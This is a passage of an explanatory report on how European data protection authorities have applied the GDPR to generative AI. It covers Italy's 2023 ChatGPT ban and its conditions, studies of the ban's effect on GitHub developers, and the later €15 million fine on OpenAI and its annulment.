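# How data protection authorities came to regulate generative AI: cases, powers and results

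## Why privacy regulators acted on AI first, and with what powers

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. The main data protection law in Europe is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Each EU country has at least one data protection authority, an independent public body that enforces the GDPR there. Italy's is the Garante and Ireland's is the Data Protection Commission, or DPC. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings the national authorities together, issues common opinions and settles disputes between them.

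Since 2023, these authorities and their counterparts elsewhere have suspended, fined or negotiated changes to some of the best-known generative AI services, which produce new text, images or sound from patterns in existing data. Such products were years away when legislators adopted the GDPR in April 2016. The US company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had a reported one million users within five days, according to *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry. Italy banned it in March 2023.

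Nobody had given privacy regulators a mandate over AI, and the EU's AI Act dates from 2024 and applies in stages. But legislators had meant the GDPR to apply to any technology, and they defined its terms broadly enough to cover almost anything a company does with data about people. When complaints about chatbots came in, there was no dedicated AI regulator yet, but the privacy authorities already had a law that applied and the power to stop a service.

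### Why a 2016 law covers generative AI

Privacy regulators were able to act on AI first largely because the GDPR defines its terms broadly. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, including someone who can be identified only indirectly, for example from a job title and a home town. Processing is anything an organisation does with such data, including collecting, storing, using and erasing them. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how the data are processed. Under Article 3, a company with no office in the EU still falls under the GDPR if it offers goods or services to people there, whether they pay or not.

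In May 2024 the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce reported its preliminary views. It divided ChatGPT's development and use into five stages. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* lists them as collecting training data, pre-processing the data, training, prompts and output, and training again on the prompts. OpenAI needs a legal justification for each stage, so it can comply at one stage and still breach the law at another.

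Collection usually means web scraping, the automated copying of web pages. News sites, social networks, forums and blogs are full of names, pictures and contact details, which remain personal data even when the page is public. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, describe crawlers that add every link they find to the list of pages to visit, which can leave the company using them with little knowledge of whose data it holds. A developer that hires someone else to scrape and gives them instructions is generally still the controller, and a developer that buys a finished dataset is responsible for its own reuse of it.

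Cleaning personal data and training a model on them also plainly count as processing. Whether the finished model still contains personal data is a separate dispute.

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and often about other people's as well. The legal scholar Ruschemeier points out in *Generative AI and Data Protection* that users can consent to the processing of their own data, but not for other people they describe in a prompt. When a chatbot's answer includes a statement about a real person, its operator is processing that person's data, and on Ruschemeier's reading this holds whether or not the statement is true.

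### The duties that the cases turn on

Article 6 requires any processing to have at least one of six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. Most of these don't apply to scraping. A company that copies a large part of the web has no contract with the people described there and no practical way to ask for their consent, and the EDPB adds that a website's failure to block scrapers does not amount to its users' consent. That leaves legitimate interests, which allows processing without consent if the controller passes a three-step test.

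1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. Developing a conversational agent can qualify. For a general-purpose model with no settled use, the EDPB recommends that the developer at least state the objective, for instance whether it is commercial or scientific.
2. The processing must be necessary. It has to serve the interest, and there must be no equally effective and less intrusive way to do so. Narrower collection criteria might be such a way, as might synthetic data or pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names.
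3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest. This balancing test takes in how sensitive the data are, how many people the processing affects, what could happen to them and what they could reasonably expect. If the balance comes out against the company, it can add safeguards beyond those the law already demands and weigh again.

Two of the EDPB's examples have opposite outcomes. An organisation that gathers public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator cannot rely on legitimate interests if it does nothing extra to protect the recordings or limit misuse. A developer of a text system generally can if it uses only freely accessible material that people have plainly made public themselves, respects copyright, limits the model's tendency to reproduce its training data, restricts problematic output, helps people to exercise their rights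 and names its sources. In cases between these two, people's expectations matter a great deal. The EDPB reasons that people who post on an open platform that warns of scraping can expect their posts to be scraped, but not if the platform blocks scrapers and forbids AI training.

These guidelines date from July 2026, more than three years after Italy's ban. In the early cases, companies and authorities could rely only on the text of the GDPR and some general case law.

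Ruschemeier doubts that the test can justify training on scraped data. The GDPR assumes that somebody can identify each piece of data and weigh the interests of the person behind it, which nobody can do for a scrape of most of the internet. Ruschemeier also cites a ruling against Meta, the owner of Facebook, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that users could not reasonably expect personalised advertising without their consent, and that their rights overrode Meta's interest in financing itself that way. If that interest is not enough, a commercial model built on everybody's data looks hard to justify too. But the analogy is imperfect, because Meta was profiling identified users to target them, which is a more direct intrusion than using one old forum post among billions to train a language model. The EDPB accepts training on large volumes of data in principle and asks whether the safeguards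 for the dataset as a whole are good enough. Ruschemeier and the EDPB probably disagree mainly about whether such safeguards can replace weighing each person's interests.

Legislators may settle part of this. EU governments agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their text would state explicitly that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains, but it is not law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position only in February 2027. The European Commission had also proposed to narrow the definition of personal data, so that pseudonymised data would no longer count as personal for a company without the means to re-identify anyone, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation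 Proposal*. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments want to keep the existing definition. A narrower definition could matter more than any change to legal bases, because the GDPR does not cover data that are not personal.

People can still object when a company relies on legitimate interests to use their data. Under Article 21 they may do so on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. The EDPB suggests that companies go further and let people opt out in advance, without giving reasons.

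Special category data are data on health, sex life, religion, political opinions and similar matters. Article 9 prohibits processing them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person's having manifestly made them public. A scraper cannot reliably sort them out beforehand, so on a strict reading large-scale scraping would almost always be unlawful. The EDPB looks for a way round this in a 2019 judgment about search engines, *GC and Others*, where the Court of Justice applied the prohibition only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer may be able to invoke that reasoning if:

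- its processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways,
- it picks up sensitive data only incidentally,
- it cannot readily tell what it has picked up, and
- it takes real measures, which include filtering before collection, deleting what it finds afterwards, testing the model against extraction and monitoring the output.

The opening is small, and it rests on a comparison between search engines and language models that can be disputed. Ruschemeier, writing about a different search engine judgment, argues that an operator can remove or correct a source in a search index, whereas a language model generates a new text each time.

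Transparency means telling people what happens to their data. Under Article 13, a chatbot's operator must inform users when it collects data from them, and the ChatGPT taskforce applied this to prompts that the operator will reuse for training. When the data comes from elsewhere, Article 14 requires the company to inform people within a month at most, unless informing each person is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Even then, it must publish the information. In the EDPB's examples, a developer that gathers twenty years of posts without direct identifiers may publish a notice, but one that collects posts from a closed group of 5,000 people with known email addresses must write to all of them.

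Personal data must be accurate for the purpose it is used for, and people have a right to have it corrected. The accuracy requirement is difficult for systems that generate plausible text. The taskforce wanted OpenAI to warn users that answers may be biased or made up but, according to William Fry, did not consider a warning enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

Article 25 requires data protection by design, which means a company must build in safeguards both when it plans a system and when it runs one, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. By default, the system should process only the data each purpose requires.

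Children get extra protection. Their interests weigh more heavily in the balancing test. Where a company relies on consent for an online service, Article 8 lets children give it themselves from age 16, which countries may lower to 13. Below that age a parent must agree, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check. In practice, the argument has been about age verification. Failings in it were part of the basis for the Italian fines on OpenAI and on Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, alongside failings on legal basis and transparency, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in 2025.

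### What an authority can order

Under Article 58 an authority can demand any information it needs from a company, audit it, and obtain access to its data and premises. If it finds a problem, or sees one coming, it can:

- warn the company that planned processing is likely to break the law;
- reprimand it for processing that has already done so;
- order it to comply, in a specified way and by a specified date;
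- limit or ban processing, temporarily or for good;
- order it to correct or erase personal data;
- suspend transfers of data to a country outside the EU;
- fine it, in addition to any of these measures or instead of them.

The power to ban processing is the one that has made headlines. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so an order to stop processing the data of people in Italy is in practice an order to switch the service off there. Unlike a fine, which comes after the event, the order affects the product itself. The power to order erasure is less clear for AI, because Article 58 refers to personal data and does not expressly mention trained models. Companies can challenge any binding decision in the courts of the authority's own country.

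Article 83 sets two ceilings for fines. The higher ceiling is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is greater. It applies to breaches of the basic principles, of the rules on legal basis and special category data, or of people's rights, and to disobeying an authority's order. The lower ceiling is €10 million or 2%, and it applies to lesser breaches, including those of the rules on data protection by design, children's consent and naming a representative in the EU.

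A hypothetical company with a worldwide turnover of €3 billion last year could be fined up to €120 million, because 4% of its turnover is more than €20 million. If its turnover were €100 million, 4% would be only €4 million, so the ceiling would be €20 million. The 4% figure sets the ceiling once turnover exceeds €500 million. Because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, the ceiling lags behind when a company is growing fast, as AI companies often are. The authority must set a proportionate fine within the ceiling, considering factors such as the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was deliberate, how many people it affected and how far the company cooperated.

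### Which authority acts

Under the one-stop-shop, a company that operates across the EU mostly answers to one authority rather than to each national authority separately. Article 56 gives the lead on the company's cross-border processing to the authority in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. For many large technology companies, that is Ireland's DPC.

Under Article 60, the lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If it accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, with two weeks for further comments. If it rejects one, the EDPB decides the point by a binding vote, normally within a month or two and by a two-thirds majority. This procedure makes decisions consistent but slow, and an authority whose own residents are complaining may have to wait for the Irish authority.

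In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 lets an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people bypass the usual cooperation procedure and immediately adopt provisional measures. These apply only on its own territory and for three months at most. The authority can then ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, which the board must adopt within two weeks by simple majority. An authority can also request such a decision when the competent authority has failed to act. Under Article 61, if another authority does not answer a formal request for assistance within a month, urgency is presumed and the requesting authority does not have to prove it.

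The one-stop-shop does not apply to a company with no establishment in the EU. Such a company has no lead authority, and every national authority can use its full powers on its own territory. OpenAI was in that position until February 2024. Under Article 27, a company without an establishment must normally name a representative, a person or firm in an EU country where it has users, to act as a contact for authorities and individuals. Naming one does not bring the company under the one-stop-shop. Andrews, in *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances*, reports a consumer group's view that all EU authorities could act on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek because its maker had named no representative, but they could have acted even if it had named one.

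### Privacy law outside the EU

Regulators outside the EU have different powers. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* keeps the EU text's Article 58 powers, but the UK is outside the one-stop-shop, and Slaughter and May point to a 2025 statute that obliges its regulator to promote innovation. Brazil's general data protection law resembles the GDPR in structure, and its authority can suspend processing as a precaution. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also has a comprehensive statute. Andrews suggests that it may have had more leverage than the European regulators in the DeepSeek case because the company had named a domestic representative in South Korea and wanted to cooperate. Canada's federal law for private companies relies much more on consent, and when the first chatbot cases began, the federal commissioner could investigate and recommend but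 not fine. The United States has no general federal privacy statute. Its Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, acts against unfair or deceptive business practices and has used settlements to make companies delete models as well as data. Despite these differences, privacy regulators took up generative AI together early on through their worldwide forum, the Global Privacy Assembly. It adopted a resolution on generative AI in October 2023, and its *Interim report on the work conducted by the AIWG members* (2024) has a chapter on members' enforcement actions.

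### Regulators of AI in practice

Based on this activity, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, described data protection authorities as "de facto" regulating generative AI, and Ruschemeier writes that they "are already AI regulators". Whatever its formal title, an authority is regulating AI if it can decide whether a chatbot is available in a country, what the chatbot's maker may train it on and what the maker must tell users.

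This seems right as a description of the authorities' powers, but how much they can regulate with them is more doubtful. Ruschemeier stresses that individuals exercise their rights one at a time while AI systems use nearly everyone's data at once, which leaves the rights to correction and erasure unenforceable in practice. The authorities are also short of staff. Vincenzo Tiani, also of the Future of Privacy Forum, told Andrews that they lack the time and resources to investigate every new product and will have to rely on consumer groups and the press to alert them. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written after a Rome court annulled the fine on OpenAI, is subtitled "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". The law also lets an authority act only where a system processes personal data, so a model that gives dangerous chemistry advice,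 or fails at its job in ways that involve nobody's data, is outside its reach.

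## Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for people in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023, after the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered it to stop processing their data. ChatGPT had about 1.8 million monthly active users in Italy at the time, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed its investigation. OpenAI restored the service only after publishing new privacy notices, setting up forms for people to object to the use of their data for training, and starting to ask users their age. The Garante had used the same kind of emergency order against Replika in February 2023 and later used it against DeepSeek.

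### The data breach and the emergency order

On 20 March 2023 a bug in an open-source software library made ChatGPT show some users the titles of other people's conversations. The bug may also have exposed the names and email addresses of subscribers to the paid version, along with the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. OpenAI fixed it the same day and emailed everyone it might have affected, including 440 people in Italy. OpenAI reported the breach to Ireland's DPC, because it was about to open an Irish subsidiary, but not to the Garante. The Garante opened an investigation after reading about the breach in the press.

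Ten days after the breach, the Garante's president signed emergency order no. 112. Italian rules allow the president to act alone when a matter is too urgent to wait for the authority's four-member board, as long as the board ratifies the decision at its next meeting, within 30 days. The board ratified the order on 8 April.

The breach prompted the investigation, but the order does not rest on it. The Garante mentioned the breach when it announced the ban, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported. The order itself, which is available in English as the Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), refers only to media reports about how ChatGPT works, and then makes four objections:

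- OpenAI gave no information to its users or to the other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data and training on them.
- What ChatGPT said about people was not always true, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum of 13, and younger children could get answers unsuitable for them.

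All four would have held if the bug had never occurred.

The Garante used its power under Article 58 of the GDPR to limit processing temporarily. The limit covered all personal data of people in Italy and took effect as soon as OpenAI received the order. OpenAI could have faced a fine in the GDPR's higher tier for disobeying the order and, under Italian law, disobedience could have led to a prison sentence of three months to two years. Because OpenAI had no EU establishment yet, the Garante did not need the exceptional procedure in Article 66.

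OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy and telling the Garante that it wanted to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

### The nine conditions

OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, days after the ban. Its senior managers spoke to the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and on 6 and 7 April it sent letters offering to cooperate and asking the Garante to lift the ban. The Garante then issued order no. 114, published as *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI later said it had sent a "letter of commitments" before this order, so the order's conditions were probably based partly on its own offers. Two days after the order, the EDPB set up its ChatGPT taskforce.

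The order set nine conditions. The first seven were due by 30 April, and the ban would be suspended once OpenAI had met them. The other two had later deadlines, but all nine were binding, so OpenAI could be fined for missing any of them.

| Condition | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice explaining training to users and non-users | Added a notice on training to its privacy policy and help centre | Accepted |
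| 2. Let people in Italy, including non-users, object to training on data obtained from third parties | Put up an online form, open to people across Europe | Accepted |
| 3. Let people have false output about them corrected, or their data erased if correction is technically impossible | Took requests by email or form, and said it was still researching correction | Partly met |
| 4. Show the notice before registration, and to existing users when they return | Added links to the home, login and registration pages, and a pop-up for existing users | Accepted |
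| 5. Stop relying on contract to train on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interests | Chose legitimate interests | Accepted |
| 6. Give users an easy way to object to training on their chats | Offered an opt-out form | Accepted |
| 7. Add an age gate based on the age users declare | Asked new users for a date of birth, refused under-13s and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent | Accepted |
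| 8. Submit an age verification plan by 31 May and start using it by 30 September | Proposed five methods in May and chose an outside company, Yoti, in September | No breach found |
| 9. Run an information campaign by 15 May, agreed with the Garante | Gave a newspaper interview, bought space in two newspapers, made a web page and proposed a video | Not met |

"Accepted" here means that the Garante let the service return on that basis and did not later find a breach of the condition. OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned the same day, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reported that the Garante welcomed the changes but reminded OpenAI that it still had to introduce an age verification system and run an information campaign.

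According to OpenAI, users had been able to opt out of training since ChatGPT's launch, first by contacting customer support and from February 2023 through an online form, so the sixth condition mostly made an existing option easier to find. People who had never used ChatGPT had no such option until the Garante intervened, and they had the least reason to suspect that OpenAI held their data. The second condition may therefore have been the most valuable of the nine.

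The third condition was the hardest to meet. OpenAI said it tries to correct a false statement about someone by training the model further, and if that fails, it stops the person's details from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. The Garante later called OpenAI's accuracy measures partial.

The age gate was weak, since a ten-year-old could get past it with a false date of birth. It was also looser than the one the Garante had first described. In a statement of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante said users would have to declare that they were over 18, but OpenAI's gate admitted anyone aged 13 or over who said a parent had agreed.

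The eighth condition was meant to replace the existing age check with a stronger one. In May, OpenAI proposed five methods, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit card checks. The Garante replied that the choice was OpenAI's. OpenAI hired Yoti and, after a short trial, settled on three options for users in Italy: a selfie from which software estimates the user's age, a scan of an identity document, or a small temporary charge to a credit card. Yoti told OpenAI only whether the user had passed. OpenAI maintained that neither the GDPR nor Italian law required any of this and that it had complied voluntarily.

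The Garante was dissatisfied with OpenAI's information campaign. It wanted OpenAI to use radio, television, newspapers and the internet to tell Italians that it had probably collected their data and that they could have them erased, and it wanted to approve the content first. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI reported an interview with its chief technology officer in *La Repubblica*, space it had bought in that paper and in *La Stampa*, a web page, and a video it hoped to make with the Garante. It had not agreed any of this with the Garante beforehand. Three days later the Garante objected strongly. OpenAI then offered to add radio and television messages, but in June the Garante judged that its plans fell short and refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

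OpenAI said there had been a misunderstanding. It had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023, no marketing department and about a month to organise a national campaign. These limits explain why the campaign was modest, but not why OpenAI failed to show it to the Garante first. In 2024 the Garante found that this failure had breached its order, and the breach became one of the grounds for the €15 million fine that a court later annulled.

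### Why it took only four weeks

When ChatGPT came back, the Garante had not established any violation. It had issued the emergency order before hearing OpenAI's side, and it sent its first request for information on 4 April, when the service was already offline. It formally notified OpenAI of the alleged violations in January 2024 and ruled on them that November, nineteen months after the ban.

The GDPR allows this order of events, which makes delay hurt the company rather than the regulator. A company facing a possible fine can keep its product running while it argues for years, but OpenAI went without Italian users for as long as the ban was in dispute. As a foreign company, it had 60 days to challenge the ban in court, but the ban lasted less than half that time.

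The Garante's conditions were also fairly easy to meet, since a web team could add the notices, links, forms and age question. None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain or delete a model, or to remove anything from its existing training data. If they had, OpenAI might well have stayed out of Italy for much longer.

Order no. 114 did not settle whether OpenAI's scraping of personal data from the web had been lawful. In its emergency order, the Garante had objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's data to train on. The fifth condition dealt only with data from ChatGPT's users, and the Garante reserved the right to check later whether legitimate interests justified using it. For everyone else whose data OpenAI had taken from the web, order no. 114 required a notice and a way to object.

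It's hard to know how much OpenAI would have changed without the ban. The company says that it began documenting its legal basis in January 2023 and updated its privacy policy on 14 March, before the Garante acted. It added the objection form for non-users and the age gate only after the ban. At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI told the Garante that its guidance had improved data protection at the company and that the changes had become permanent. OpenAI still faced a possible fine, which gave it a reason to praise the regulator, but the timing of the changes supports its account.

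The Garante probably also lost leverage over OpenAI when it lifted the ban. The only condition it found OpenAI had breached, a requirement to run an advertising campaign, was due on 15 May, more than two weeks after ChatGPT returned. The Garante could have imposed a new ban because the campaign was poor, but it would have struggled to defend that as urgent. However, OpenAI introduced age verification in the autumn, when no ban was in force.

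### What the ban did to programmers' work

Economists have used the ban as a natural experiment. People who choose to use a new tool may differ in skill or motivation from those who don't, which usually makes the tool's effect hard to measure. In Italy, everyone lost official access at once, for reasons unrelated to how they were working.

Three studies looked at GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, which records the time of every public action. All three used difference-in-differences, which measures how activity in Italy changed after the ban and subtracts the change in similar countries over the same period. If activity fell by 10% in Italy and by 4% in France, the researchers would attribute the remaining 6 percentage points to the ban. This works only if activity in both countries would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

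The first study of the ban's effects appeared within weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that a developer publishes for others to download, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. These users' chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4%. Their total activity and two broader measures of their output did not change significantly. Users who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

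One of the eight results for those two days was statistically significant. If the ban had no effect and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still be about one in three. The tests overlap, so this estimate is rough, but it is a good reason not to repeat the 50% figure as a finding about Italian programmers in general.

The same paper has better evidence that people looked for ways around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can get around it by making a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched about VPNs without the ban. On the first working day of the ban, these searches were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point scale, and they averaged about 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting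 from, also rose. About 9% more people connected that week through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block.

The timing of the VPN searches and Tor use makes it very likely that some Italians kept using ChatGPT throughout the ban, although not everyone who searches for a VPN uses one, and people use Tor for many other things. Many employers also forbid both on work computers. Continued access would mean that the ban protected people's data less completely than the Garante's order suggested. It would also tend to make any effect the researchers measured look smaller than it was, because part of the group that had supposedly lost ChatGPT still had it.

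A year later the two economists replaced their paper with a larger one that had quite different results. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) followed 36,358 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the first four working days after the weekend on which it began. Their main measure was no longer releases but whether a user had done any productive work on GitHub that day, such as submitting code or closing an issue (a reported bug or request). The ban had no significant overall effect on this measure, though Italians did close fewer issues.

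Less experienced developers, whom the study defined as those who had opened their GitHub accounts in 2017 or later, unexpectedly did more after losing ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 1.9 percentage points, from an average of 23.4%. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes, which the study treats as a sign of quality. Experienced developers were largely unaffected.

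The paper's explanation is that ChatGPT often produced faulty code, and beginners lost time because they could not see the faults. It cites a study of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, and users missed the errors 39% of the time. The paper also acknowledges that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

The rise in daily output is only weakly significant, and it stops being significant after correction for the number of tests, although one alternative measure of output holds up somewhat better. The rise in accepted changes easily remains significant after the correction, but some of it may have been a return to normal. The same analysis of the week before the ban, when no effect was expected, showed that accepted changes in Italy had fallen relative to the other countries, and that week was also the baseline for the main comparison. Among less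 experienced users, the fall was about half the size of the later rise.

The third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found almost the opposite. It tracked 88,022 developers of open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse, in Italy, France and Portugal during the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after. It counted the projects each developer started, the pieces of code they submitted and the changes they proposed, and matched Italians with French and Portuguese developers who had similar records.

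Developers in Italy were 6.4% less productive during the ban, and their productivity returned to its earlier level afterwards. Among novices, the quarter of developers with the newest accounts, productivity dropped by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced developers showed no significant change. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, though this result is only weakly significant.

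Bonabi and colleagues also report that ChatGPT increases knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%, but this finding is less convincing. Knowledge sharing did not fall significantly when Italians lost ChatGPT. It rose above its original level after they got it back, and the researchers suggest this is because developers then had spare capacity. That's possible, but if ChatGPT had been supporting this work all along, one would expect some decline during the ban. Something else that happened in Italy in May could explain the rise.

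The productivity result is more robust, but the drop varied by week. It was clear in the first week of the ban, close to zero in the third, and visible again in the fourth, though only weakly significant.

### Why the studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few, because software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing that take weeks. The criticism is fair, but it does not explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues estimate the largest overall drop in the first week of April 2023. That week includes the four days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall effect and an improvement among the less experienced.

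Differences in measurement probably matter more. The 2024 study mainly measured whether someone did anything productive on a given day, while the 2025 study measured how much they did in a week. A developer who still worked every day but submitted half as much code would look unchanged in the first study and much less productive in the second. But measurement cannot be the whole explanation either, because the 2024 study also counted actions and still found an increase among less experienced users.

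The studies also define beginners differently. In the 2024 study, they were about half the sample and included people with six years on GitHub, while in the 2025 study they were the newest quarter. ChatGPT could conceivably have held back people with some experience and helped complete newcomers, but neither study tests this. Both also measure experience by account age, although a veteran programmer can open a new account. The studies also use different comparison countries.

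Kreitmeir and Raschky write that rival chatbots such as Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible to Italians during the ban, but Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had launched in Europe, and they give later launch dates for both. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types, kept working. Bonabi and colleagues checked whether people had switched to Copilot by comparing projects in programming languages it fully supports with projects in other languages. Productivity fell by similar amounts in both, which suggests that few people switched.

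Their check on VPNs is weaker. They reran the analysis on the first week of the ban alone, assuming that few people would have been using VPNs so early, and got similar results. But searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day. If many developers were getting around the block, the true effect of losing ChatGPT was probably larger than 6.4%.

Of the three, the 2025 study deserves the most weight on the overall effect because it is the largest and covers both the whole ban and the period after access returned. The ban seems to have caused a modest, temporary loss. It is still unclear whether beginners gained or lost. The 50% figure from 2023 should be dropped.

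This evidence comes from spring 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old and ran on GPT-3.5, or on GPT-4 for subscribers. Programmers mostly pasted code into it and copied answers out. A similar ban today would interrupt much more work, and a newer model's mistakes might not slow beginners down in the same way. The studies also cover only public activity on GitHub, so they leave out private company code and other professions.

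Kreitmeir and Raschky reasonably conclude that policymakers should consider the economic cost before banning a digital technology, but none of the three studies tries to estimate what people gained in privacy. The Garante thought that the training data might concern the entire Italian population. Most of these people had never used ChatGPT, and they could not object to OpenAI's use of their data until April 2023. To estimate the value of being able to object, researchers would need to know how many people used the new forms and whether ChatGPT then revealed less about them.

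## Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI and its annulment

The Garante closed its ChatGPT investigation by fining OpenAI €15 million, in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December. On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court held that Ireland's DPC should have taken over the case in February 2024, when it recognised OpenAI's Irish company as an EU establishment. The fine was the only one issued under the GDPR for the launch of ChatGPT, but the Garante also issued a GDPR fine to Luka over another generative AI product, Replika.

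### The five breaches

In decision no. 755, the Garante judged OpenAI's practices mostly as they stood on 30 March 2023, the day of the emergency order. It found five breaches and gave each a completion date.

| Breach | Completed, according to the Garante | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No proof that OpenAI had chosen a legal basis for training before launch (Articles 5 and 6) | 30 November 2022 | Part of a joint €9 million |
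| Inadequate information for users and non-users (Articles 5, 12 and 13) | 30 November 2022 | Part of a joint €9 million |
| No age checks (Articles 24 and 25) | 30 November 2022 | Part of a joint €9 million |
| Data breach not reported to the Garante (Article 33) | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Information campaign not carried out as ordered (Article 83) | 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |

OpenAI's privacy policy was in English only, and new users could not read it before they typed in their details. It covered the data OpenAI collected from its users and gave "improving" its services as one purpose. The Garante thought that nobody would understand this to mean training a language model. People who did not use ChatGPT got no notice. OpenAI replied that it had published some 170 posts, papers and articles about its work since 2016. The Garante saw no reason why ordinary people would have looked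 for them, especially since OpenAI itself described ChatGPT's popularity as a surprise.

The finding on age checks rests partly on contract law. OpenAI relied on its contract with each user as the legal basis for providing the service, and its terms required users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission. Without any checks, OpenAI could not show that its contracts with teenagers were valid. The Garante dropped a separate charge under Article 8, the rule on children's consent, because OpenAI did not rely on consent.

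OpenAI had reported the data breach only to the DPC, expecting it to pass the information on. OpenAI met the GDPR's 72-hour deadline, but its Irish company did not exist until the following day. The Garante therefore held that OpenAI should have notified every authority whose residents were affected.

The Garante did not decide a sixth charge, that ChatGPT produced false statements about people, and referred it to Ireland's DPC. OpenAI was still working on accuracy in February 2024, so the Garante treated any breach as ongoing and therefore as a matter for the DPC.

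### The finding about training data

On the first breach in the table, the Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis before the launch. This finding is narrower than many summaries suggest. For example, Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, wrote for the Cross-Border Data Forum that the Garante had found OpenAI training ChatGPT "without an adequate legal basis".

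The Garante first addressed when the GDPR began to apply. OpenAI said it had collected its training data in the United States before offering anything to Europeans, and that the GDPR became relevant only once people in the EU discovered ChatGPT and began to use it as a service. The Garante answered that the test is whether a company intends to offer a service to people in the EU, not whether they happen to find it. ChatGPT was free, online and open to Europeans from 30 November 2022. The Garante took OpenAI's work on its legal basis, which began six weeks later, as further evidence of that intention.

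The Garante then looked for proof that OpenAI had chosen a legal basis by the launch date. Article 5(2) requires the controller to demonstrate compliance, so missing paperwork counts against the company. OpenAI produced two documents, both written after the launch: an impact assessment first drafted on 24 February 2023 and an undated assessment of its legitimate interests, which it later said it had drafted by the same day. Its updated privacy policy, which mentioned legitimate interests in developing its services, also came after the launch, in March 2023.

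The Garante left Ireland to decide whether legitimate interests could justify the training, because OpenAI was still relying on that legal basis. A competent memo dated 29 November 2022 might therefore have been enough to avoid this finding. Other developers wanted to know whether they could train on scraped personal data, and decision 755 would not have settled this even if it had been upheld.

According to the decision, OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a freely available archive of web pages, and that it had licensed or produced the rest. OpenAI filtered out some sites that held large amounts of personal information, but said it could not exclude such information altogether because its models needed it to learn how language works and to answer users' questions.

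### How the Garante reached €15 million

Article 83(3) limits the total fine for several breaches in linked processing to the maximum for the most serious one. The Garante applied this rule to the failings on legal basis, information and age checks, and considered the lack of information the most serious. It fined OpenAI separately for two other breaches.

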